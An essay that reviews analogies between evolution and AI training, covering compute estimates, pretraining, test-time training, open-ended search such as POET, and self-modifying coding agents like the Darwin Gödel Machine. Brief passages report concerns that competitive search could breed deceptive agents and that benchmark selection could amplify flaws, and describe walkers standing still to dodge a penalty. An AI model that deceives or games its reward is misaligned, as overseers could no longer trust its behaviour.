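- Manufacturing a human-made object tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as producing its natural counterpart. Cotra thought training a model was somewhat like manufacturing.
- Babies may be born with useful expectations about the world that a model would have to acquire in some other way.

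Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median about 1,000 times higher, or roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. She then ruled out totals below AlphaStar's and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, because companies could have afforded such training runs and would probably have built transformative AI already if that much compute were enough. This removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability. It also raised the median, which probably explains why Epoch AI gives her final figure as about 10²⁸ FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%.

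Byrnes guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full runs to find a learning algorithm and settings that worked. Each run is one outer-loop evaluation, so the total is:

$$(10\ \text{to}\ 100) \times 10^{24} = 10^{25}\ \text{to}\ 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If each run instead takes Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP, the total is 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. That is still less than her median of about 10³¹ for short-horizon neural networks, and thousands of times less than her median for the genome anchor.

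When someone in the discussion asked how his analogy would change the timeline, Byrnes said he didn't know offhand. Another participant estimated from Cotra's charts that, with her other assumptions unchanged, it would imply about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035. Her own central date was about 2050.

The participant didn't say which version of the lifetime figure this used, but the higher one fits better. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $100 million to $1 billion, which large companies could have paid well before 2035. At the same price, 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP would cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion, so it would become affordable only after years of progress in hardware and algorithms.

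### Byrnes's case for a lower figure

Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) argues that even 10²⁴ FLOP may be too high. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people can understand it although nobody does yet, and that someone will eventually work it out. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions.

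These assumptions would explain why companies haven't trained such a model, since they don't have the algorithm. By 2022, Google had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, but Byrnes would not expect an ordinary neural network to learn as well as a brain from the same amount of computation.

He also thinks Cotra's comparison with manufacturing counts the same inefficiency twice. Her figure for the brain is an estimate of the computation a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it already allows for the differences between chips and neurons. Once people understood the algorithm, they might need much less computation. For example, simulating a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer could replace the simulation with one line of code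 for a sine wave.

Byrnes concludes that training could plausibly cost less than 10 million dollars, and that the software and hardware could plausibly be ready within ten years of someone understanding the algorithm. By "plausibly" he means a probability of more than about 25%. But he gives no date for the discovery. If the missing algorithm is the main obstacle, we can't use trends in the price of compute to predict when it will arrive, so the estimate of 2035 has little support under his own assumptions.

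### Whether hand-written code could be enough

Nobody has yet written a learning rule that matches a person's ability to learn a wide range of new skills from little data. One commenter asked how current algorithms would reach that level if the learning that happens inside a trained model such as GPT-3 didn't count. Byrnes expects people to invent better algorithms, just as they invented the transformer. He also thinks GPT-3 is strong evidence that a simple, human-written rule can learn a great deal of common sense. But GPT-3 needed an enormous amount of text to do this, so it isn't evidence that such a rule can learn from little data.

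In the lifetime essay, he says a brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as the brain does. This follows if the algorithm really is similar, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one. The gap between how much data current algorithms and people need may also be smaller than it looks. A commenter estimated that DeepMind's Atari agents needed about 1,000 times as much data as a person to play equally well, but noted that this ignores everything the person had learned before playing. A ten-year-old has already had about 300 million seconds of experience.

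Infants may also start with more than a general learning algorithm. If so, Cotra notes, researchers might have to work out how to program in what infants start with, or give the model extra time to learn it. Byrnes thinks people learn almost all of their knowledge during their lives, although he accepts that the brain is better prepared to notice some patterns than others. He originally supported his view about learned knowledge by comparing the genome's size with the number of synapses. A reader then pointed out that synapses don't necessarily store much information, since a perfectly regular grid would store none. Byrnes accepted the correction but thinks his conclusion still holds under very conservative assumptions.

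The genome also influences what a brain tries to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In his account, engineers would imitate the learning subsystem but replace the brain's reward function with their own, a rule that scores an AI's behaviour. The article's author, however, has proposed that evolution probably built many specific cost functions, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. If good learning depends on these, engineers would have to find substitutes for them as well as copying the learning subsystem.

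The number of runs is the least certain part of the estimate. Byrnes said his guess of 10 to 100 was "not based on anything in particular". He suggested looking at how often researchers repeat their largest training runs, and in the lifetime essay he lowered the number to perhaps one or two, plus many smaller experiments. He gives the example of GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings.

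This worked for GPT-3 because small language models were a good guide to large ones. It might not work for a new kind of learner, especially if the learner's weaknesses appear only after years of subjective experience. The count of full runs also leaves out the compute that the smaller experiments use.

The number of runs affects how long the work takes as well as its cost. Byrnes calculates that a lifetime of training would take about 140 days if it could run in parallel as well as AlphaStar's training did. Two runs in sequence would take about nine months, ten nearly four years, and a hundred 38 years. Faster hardware would shorten this, and researchers could try several versions at once. But they could learn from a run's mistakes only after seeing them, so the difference between his two guesses could affect the date more than the budget.

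Byrnes has continued to defend brain-like AGI. In *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues in his revised series that today's language models are not AGI and that good benchmark results hide large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long tasks on their own. He still emphasises explicit reward functions and continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it.

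## Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Byrnes admitted that his argument would be weakest if training produced a model that could keep learning by itself, and GPT-3 could do some of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, calls in-context learning the inner loop of meta-learning. The outer loop is then pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token of text.

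Text often contains small tasks that repeat, such as a list of English words with their French translations. A model can predict the later lines better if it infers the kind of list from the earlier ones. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that enable this inference, although nobody chose the tasks or wrote an inner learning rule. After training, GPT-3 continues the pattern when a user puts 10 to 100 examples of a task into the input.

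Brown and colleagues use these labels whether the model learns a task from scratch or only recognises one from its training, though recognising a familiar task is closer to using an instinct than to learning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in its input and 71.2% when the input included other questions with their answers. Those examples didn't contain the facts it needed, so it must have learned them in pretraining. People learn such facts during their lives, so GPT-3 fits Zador's view that training does part of what evolution does and part of what lifetime learning does.

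*Agentic Large Language Models* reverses these labels, calling the pretrained model the inner loop and saying that the examples in the prompt guide the outer loop. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) keeps the same order as Brown and colleagues, and adds that the inner algorithm can have a different learning rate or different built-in assumptions from the outer one. This difference fits the comparison with biology well, since brains don't learn by natural selection.

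### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks pretraining solves a problem that evolution solved for animals. A network with random weights acts at random, so it may hardly ever earn the rewards that reinforcement learning uses to adjust its behaviour.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, notes that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn this by twitching its muscles at random, so he concludes that evolution, which he also calls an "outer loop", gave its brain a very good starting point. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they have the internet's documents, which provide feedback on every token. He writes that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", meaning that it is a practical way to get a model ready for reinforcement learning.

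He had seen the problem at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents received too few rewards to learn much. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, with much better results. This is good evidence that agents need a strong starting point, although it doesn't show that imitating human text is the only way to get one.

Karpathy also qualifies the comparison by calling language models "ghosts", because they are imperfect copies of what people have written, whereas animals come from a different process under different constraints. He thinks further training might make the models more like animals, or the models might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

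In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution mainly provides a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back. He answered that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, develops internal circuits for things like in-context learning. Only the circuits resemble what Patel thinks evolution provides.

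Karpathy suspects that the knowledge a model gains in pretraining can even hinder it. When he was writing an unusual program in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his method of coordinating several processors with the standard one. He would like researchers to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls its "cognitive core", the part that solves problems. Byrnes raised a similar worry, arguing that a model that already knows a subject has less need to learn how to learn it. But the coding example is one programmer's experience, and Karpathy presents separating the core from the knowledge as a subject for future research.

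Patel also pointed out that the two loops store very different amounts of information per token. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

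However, the ratio exaggerates how much the model learns from a prompt. One token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of new information. The rest of the 320 kilobytes comes from the model's processing of that token, which depends on what it learned in pretraining.

### Sutton's case for learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining is the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, the September 2025 interview that prompted Karpathy's post, he argued that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody gives an infant examples of the right way to move its eyes or hands. A language model instead learns what a person would say in a given situation, from text that doesn't show the model the consequences of saying it.

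Sutton also thinks an agent needs something to check its prior knowledge against. If it has a goal, it can find out whether its beliefs help it earn reward. He says next-token prediction isn't a real goal because predicting a token doesn't influence the world. Patel replied that developers can evidently add goals later, since models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world will respond.

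Sutton's most persuasive argument is that the world is too large for anyone to teach a model everything beforehand. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients want and how one company works. Sutton thinks an agent should learn these things by updating its weights as it works. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complained that a language model talks to people all day and "the weights never change".

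Patel answers that models do adapt within a conversation, for example when they identify a mistake in a proof and try another approach. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, accepts that new text changes a model's state, but says the model itself still hasn't learned.

A model with fixed weights still has an inner loop, because in-context learning fits the usual definition of one, but this loop is much more limited than an animal's. What the model learns from a conversation is lost afterwards unless someone saves it as text, and the experience can't correct the weights. By contrast, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet, even though their brains had relied on the lost sense for decades.

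Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn by copying labelled examples. They disagree more about how much an animal inherits before it learns anything. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest builds on a powerful inheritance.

Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge in principle, but he worries that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to keep relying on it. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games of Go, and its successor AlphaZero beat it without using any. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about learning from scratch in the real world.

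Sutton suggests another way to avoid starting from scratch. Every child has to learn about the world again, but a company could copy a trained agent and let the copy keep learning. The copy would inherit everything the first agent had learned, which no animal can do through its genome.

### What text adds to a genome

Pretraining also differs from evolution in that text contains the results of culture. In the Sutton interview, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills build up over generations. Someone living in the Arctic can't work out from first principles how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely. This knowledge isn't in the genome either, so they have to copy their elders, who learned from theirs.

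Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. An interviewer on the Sequoia podcast objected that the human brain has barely changed in 10,000 years, while people have accumulated knowledge throughout that time. Javed agreed that artificial agents should also learn from human culture, as part of their experience.

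So a language model gets culture from its outer loop, whereas a person gets it from the inner one.

| What the learner needs | Where a person gets it | Where a language model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A brain or network that can learn | The genome and the development it guides | Human-written code, then pretraining |
| Knowledge built up by earlier generations | Other people, during life | Pretraining on text |
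| Knowledge of its own situation | Experience, during life | The text in its input, or further training |

This makes it hard to judge pretraining by how well it imitates evolution. A pretrained model knows far more history and chemistry than any newborn, but text may be a poor source of the skills that let a zebra run. In later comments on the interview, Patel argued that imitation and learning from experience are complementary. That seems right for people, who need both to hunt seals well. This doesn't settle whether a model that first learned by imitation can then learn from experience as well as an animal does.

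### Why developers can't simply leave training on

Javed says the obvious fix, updating all the weights after each new example, damages what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, companies get around it by mixing old data with new, or by training a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The coding company Cursor has updated its autocomplete model with data from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning, but it doesn't let one person teach their own copy something specific.

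Sutton's proposed solution is to give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change when the network learns something new. In *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of his design, the agent meta-learns these step sizes while it runs. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety that a network starts with. Unlike evolution, the slower loop in this design would run within a single agent's lifetime. Javed expects that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, because the model has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge.

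Karpathy also suggests that people build up a kind of context during the day and transfer some of it into the brain's connections during sleep. He thinks language models lack this step, and imagines giving each user a small set of personal weights that could serve the same purpose.

### Training a model to learn while it reads

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model whose weights change as it processes text. A standard transformer uses full attention, which draws on every earlier token to process each new one. This gives it nearly perfect recall, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Attention in their model covers only the previous 8,000 tokens, so the model has to use its weights to store anything useful from before that.

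The inner loop starts from weights $W_0$ and reads the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens:

1. The model predicts each token in the batch from the ones before it.
2. It takes one step of gradient descent to reduce its loss on that batch.
3. It reads the next batch with the new weights.

If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update after batch $i$ is:

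$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

The outer loop trains $W_0$. It takes a text from the training data, runs the whole inner loop on it, and averages the losses over all $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T/b}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

It then computes the hypergradient of this average with respect to $W_0$, which requires gradients of gradients because each update is a gradient step. The outer loop averages over many texts, adjusts $W_0$, and repeats. The score covers the whole course of learning, as Grimmer says evolution's does, and each prediction is scored before the model trains on the answer.

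The outer loop makes a large difference. Tandon and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model without attention, which took only the current token as input. Updating the weights during reading helped only slightly when they had trained the starting weights in the ordinary way, as if the weights would never change. When they instead trained the starting weights to perform well after the updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

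To limit forgetting and instability, the full version's inner loop changes only part of each layer in the last quarter of the network, and those layers also contain a fixed component that preserves knowledge from pretraining. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating three wasn't.

Their largest model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better on average than a full-attention model of the same size. Most of this advantage came early in the text, and some of it appeared before the first update. The researchers suggest that $W_0$ only has to suit the opening of a text, because later updates will adapt the weights to the rest. Since part of the improvement comes from better starting weights, the average loss reflects more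 than what the model learns while reading.

The model was much worse at recalling details. The researchers hid a string in a long text and asked each model to find it.

| Test | Full attention | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden passkey in 128,000 tokens | 99% | 6% |
| Finding a hidden number | 86% | 5% |
| Finding a long random identifier | 64% | 3% |
| Speed of reading 128,000 tokens | 1 | 2.7 |
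| Speed of training on 128,000-token texts | 1 | 1.2 |
| Speed of training on 8,000-token texts | 1 | About 0.3 |

The 8,000-token window covers about 6% of a 128,000-token text, so the model probably found the passkey only when it was inside the window. The weight updates seem to have kept general information that helped with prediction and lost arbitrary details. People forget such details too, but an assistant that can't find a number in a contract would be of limited use.

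Slow training on short texts is also a serious drawback, since developers do most pretraining on them. Tandon and colleagues thought they could start from an ordinary pretrained transformer and add the outer loop only near the end of training, but hadn't tested this.

*Nested Learning* (2025) generalises the arrangement to more than two loops. It treats a model and its training process as a set of nested or parallel optimization problems, each with its own stream of information. On this view, an AI system may have no single boundary that corresponds to the one between evolution and lifetime learning.

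Test-time training changes a model's weights during use, as Sutton demands, but only for a short time. The weights return to $W_0$ for each new text, and 128,000 tokens take about eleven hours to read at the speed implied by Cotra's figures for GPT-3. The model also still learns by predicting text. To learn as Sutton thinks animals do, it would have to act, observe the results and keep what it learned for the next task.

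## Automating the outer search: AI-generating algorithms

Tandon and colleagues used an outer loop to find good starting weights, but they chose the architecture, the update rule and the training texts themselves. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that an automated search should eventually find all of these. His AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and produce general AI, much as evolution produced the human mind.

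Clune contrasts this with the manual path, which he thinks most researchers follow. They try to discover the parts that intelligence needs, such as attention, memory and curiosity, and someone then has to combine them into one machine. His list of possible parts has nearly sixty entries, and he calls it very incomplete. A part may also work well with some parts and badly with others. If a machine needed thirty parts and each came in three versions, there would be about 200 trillion ways to build it. The successful attempts he mentions combined about six to thirteen parts. He thinks building the whole machine might take something like the Apollo programme, whereas researchers usually work in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

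### Why a search might design better learners than people do

Clune expects automated search to replace the hand design of learning algorithms, and his main evidence is the history of machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first tried to write whole systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and used machine learning only to combine the results. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to train the entire system, which worked better and adapted to many more tasks. Speech recognition and translation changed in the same way. By the time Clune wrote, an automated search had also found the architecture with the best result on ImageNet, an image recognition test that researchers had worked on for years.

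Clune's other evidence is that evolution, a very simple search of this kind, produced human intelligence without anyone understanding what intelligence requires. An automated search can also use extra computing power as soon as it becomes available, while progress on the manual path depends on people having ideas. Clune thought the automated search was more likely to produce general AI first, although he was very uncertain and expected the manual path to give better results in the near to middle term.

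The historical argument is weaker for learning algorithms than for what they learn. In vision, training replaced hand-written detectors, but people still wrote the training rule, as Byrnes would expect. People also wrote GPT-3's training rule, and building GPT-3 didn't require combining dozens of separate parts. Clune allows that a system might learn everything from a few basic principles, but says this would look more like his approach than the manual one. That defines his approach so broadly that the success of language models is hard to count for or against it.

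The example of evolution doesn't show that people could afford such a search. Clune calls evolution's computation "unfathomable", and Cotra's median for it is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. He gives several reasons why far less might be enough:

- The outer loop doesn't have to use evolution's methods. It can follow gradients, for example.
- The search can start with neural networks, whereas evolution had to start with chemistry.
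- Researchers may be able to copy the general features that made evolution productive, such as variety and competition within each niche, without simulating a planet.
- The search can use material that people have already made, including textbooks and online videos.

Clune predicts that such shortcuts will reduce the compute needed by orders of magnitude, but he doesn't calculate how many. Even a trillionfold reduction would leave 10²⁹ FLOP, which would cost a trillion dollars at Cotra's 2020 price.

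### What the search has to find

Clune's three "pillars" are searches for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments.

An architecture search generates a network, trains it, and uses its score to choose the next one. Each evaluation in this outer loop requires training a network, so researchers sometimes train a second model to predict a network's score from its design. They can then train only the promising candidates.

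To search for learning algorithms, researchers can build networks in which some units control how fast other connections learn. The outer loop trains the network on sequences of tasks. The controlling units can learn to recognise the current task, turn on learning in the part of the network that handles it, and turn off learning everywhere else. This could prevent catastrophic forgetting, the problem that stops developers from training networks continuously. Clune and his colleagues used a related method to train a network on 600 tasks in a row.

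Clune considers generating training environments the hardest of the three, and researchers had studied it least. Meta-learning saves people from designing a learning algorithm, but they still have to design the tasks used to train it. An agent that plays Go against itself always has a suitable opponent, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry, because the game stays the same.

Clune prefers an open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges along with agents that can solve them. He expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some of these challenges. He thinks optimizing environments directly for producing intelligence would fail because early progress towards a very ambitious goal often doesn't look like progress. For example, IQ tests wouldn't help anyone breed intelligent bacteria, since all the bacteria would score zero. Similarly, a company that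 rewarded engineers for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came from radar research.

### How POET invents obstacle courses

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walks through a two-dimensional obstacle course, and a neural network with about 2,800 parameters controls its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

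A few numbers describe each course, such as the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

1. It selects courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes 512 altered copies. For example, it might make the gaps slightly wider.
2. It runs the parent course's agent on each copy. If the score is below 50 or above 300, it discards the copy as too hard or too easy.
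3. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from earlier ones.
4. Starting with the most novel course, it tries out all the current agents, copies the best one there and checks the difficulty again. It adds only a limited number of courses at a time.
5. It trains each agent on its own course. In every training step, it tries 512 slightly different versions of the agent's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well.
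6. At regular intervals, it tests each agent on all the other courses. If an agent from elsewhere does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

If $e(E)$ is the list of numbers that describes course $E$, and $E_1$ to $E_5$ are the five most similar courses among all those POET has accepted so far, the novelty of $E$ is its average distance from them:

$$N(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert e(E) - e(E_j) \rVert$$

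In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

POET's slower loop changes the courses and its faster loop trains the agents, but neither changes the learning rule. POET also differs from evolution in that a copied agent keeps all its learned weights.

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one, starting from random weights. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course.

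| Course | Best score from direct training | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 | 230 |

The directly trained agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. One lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

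The researchers also tried starting an agent on flat ground and gradually increasing the obstacles towards those of the target course. This often worked for the easiest group of targets, but not for the two harder groups. Moving agents between courses was also essential. When Wang and colleagues turned off these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest group.

One transfer shows why such training is hard to plan. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

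These comparisons favour POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues used only courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET might not reach a target chosen beforehand. They also gave the gradual approach only as many training steps as POET had used on the successful agent's direct ancestors, which leaves out the training of all the other agents. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment is good evidence that exploring many courses can get an agent past obstacles where direct training gets stuck, but it doesn't show that POET needs less computation to learn a particular skill.

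### Generating a wider range of environments

POET can only vary the obstacles its designers described with numbers. It will never generate a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess, so it can't produce more than a good walker however long it runs. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original also had trouble balancing creativity and optimization.

Clune's solution was to have a neural network generate the environments. In his group's Generative Teaching Networks, one network produces training data for a second network, the student. The researchers test the student on a real task and use gradients to improve the first network's data. In handwritten digit recognition, the student learned four times faster from generated images than from real ones, even though the generated images looked nothing like digits to a person.

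In theory, such a network could generate any environment, but Clune admitted there might be too many to search. He also didn't know how to score an environment when there is no target task. One of his suggestions was to reward environments in which experienced agents learn faster than beginners and still have something to learn.

Language models offer another way to generate and judge environments. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a line of research that began by using models trained on code to propose changes to programs. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC apply similar ideas to find tasks that people would consider interesting. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code", and a program can describe anything that a computer can simulate. OMNI-EPIC is therefore not limited to a fixed list of obstacles, as POET is, but its results still depend on what the language model can write and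 how realistic the simulation is.

A search that uses a language model also no longer starts from scratch, because the model has already learned a great deal from human writing. This fits Clune's proposal, since he had suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet. But if the search works, it won't show that a simple process can produce intelligence without help from beings who already have it.

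### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied an open-ended search to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software. Clune was one of the project's senior researchers. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

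The search varies the code around the language model, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps, while the model stays fixed. Selection depends on scores from either SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems in existing software, or Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

The first agent can only run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. The parent examines records of its attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually tries another 50. The strongest agents on SWE-bench try 200 in total.

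The archive keeps weak agents because they may lead to better ones later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their parents.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, on the 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
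| Polyglot, with the agent selected on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent selected on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The search found fairly ordinary engineering improvements, such as replacing a few lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

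Some of the measured improvement on Polyglot came from selecting agents that happened to suit the 50 test tasks, since the best agent's score fell from 38.0% on those tasks to 30.7% on the full set. The result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more impressive, because the newer model did no better than the old one with the starting agent's code but did much better with the evolved code.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding couldn't improve the search. Progress soon slowed. Another version kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

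One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost what the researchers call significant language model fees. Still, 80 candidates is very few for an evolutionary search. Byrnes had argued that an outer loop learns too little from each slow evaluation to design anything complicated. Here, the parent can read a record of what went wrong and use its model's knowledge of programming to suggest a fix, so the search doesn't have to rely on scores and random mutations.

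However, the system automates much less than Clune proposed. People chose the benchmarks, and the search improved only the software around the language model, whose architecture, weights and training rule never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for future work because training such models takes so much computation.

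### Later systems

People also wrote the procedure that turns the Darwin Gödel Machine's test records into instructions for the next change. They designed it for coding, which limits its use elsewhere. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite this procedure too, which brings the research closer to Clune's goal because the search can now improve part of its own method. The experiments compare the new system with the original Darwin Gödel Machine and with versions that lack either the archive or the ability to improve the procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits *Hyperagents* and a similar system with improvements across different domains.

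The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents by using a measure based on clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). An agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's ideal machine. In practice, the search has to estimate that value.

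Other designs focus on the whole population. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, and *The View from Nowhere* (October 2026) is also population-centred. Much of this research still concerns the software around a model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* is closer to Clune's second pillar because its goal is to evolve learned optimizers.

### Clune's safety concerns

Clune thinks his approach is more dangerous than building AI by hand. Training a network to play Go won't suddenly produce a general intelligence, but an open-ended search might do so once someone combines the right ingredients with enough computation, and that person might find out only afterwards. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first.

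He also worries about the values of the resulting AI. If agents have to compete as animals do, the search may favour deception and violence even though nobody intended it. Some groups might use such competition anyway if they thought it would get results faster. And if simulated agents can feel pain, the search might repeat some of the suffering that animals went through during evolution.

Clune published the proposal because he thinks technology does more good than harm, and because he expects someone to pursue the fastest path to general AI whether or not he writes about it. In that case, he would rather people knew the risks. The second reason is a reasonable argument for warning people, but it doesn't justify his request for more investment, which could make the danger arrive sooner. That request depends on his judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

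Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no harmful behaviour, though the search was small and limited to coding tasks. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated selection could make an agent's flaws worse. People can read the code that the agents change, which is an advantage over the opaque networks Clune had in mind, but the language model that writes the code is still very hard to understand.

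## Whether learning makes evolution's search easier: the Baldwin effect

Clune treats evolution as proof that a simple search can produce intelligence. How much this helps an engineer depends on how hard the search was. If evolution found working brains mostly by luck, anyone who imitates it will need an enormous number of outer-loop evaluations. But learning within lifetimes may have made good genes easier to find, in which case a program that searches for learners might benefit too. In the Baldwin effect, learning changes which genes spread, even though animals don't pass on what they have learned.

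### What Baldwin proposed

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin published the idea in 1896, as did Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn. Le, in *Organic Selection and Social Heredity*, describes Baldwin's example of animals that move into an environment for which they have no suitable instincts. Those that can learn to cope survive, which gives the population time for chance mutations that support the same behaviour to appear and spread. Later generations may then be born with some or all of what their ancestors had to learn.

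The Baldwin effect can be mistaken for Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit the traits their parents acquire. Turney explains the difference in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* with a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves. Lamarck would expect its young to have slightly longer necks. On Baldwin's account, the young inherit only the ability to stretch. Good stretchers leave more offspring, and a later mutation for a longer neck can spread because its carriers no longer have to stretch.

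Baldwin's idea also differs from genetic assimilation, the biologist Conrad Waddington's term for the process by which a trait that first develops only in response to the environment comes to develop without that trigger. Genetic assimilation needn't involve learning. People often confuse the two because George Gaylord Simpson, who named the Baldwin effect in 1953, described it in two stages: learners take over the population, and then innate traits replace the learned ones because learning has drawbacks. Simpson doubted that the effect was important. Ernst Mayr and Theodosius Dobzhansky later rejected the second stage because they expected selection to favour flexibility.

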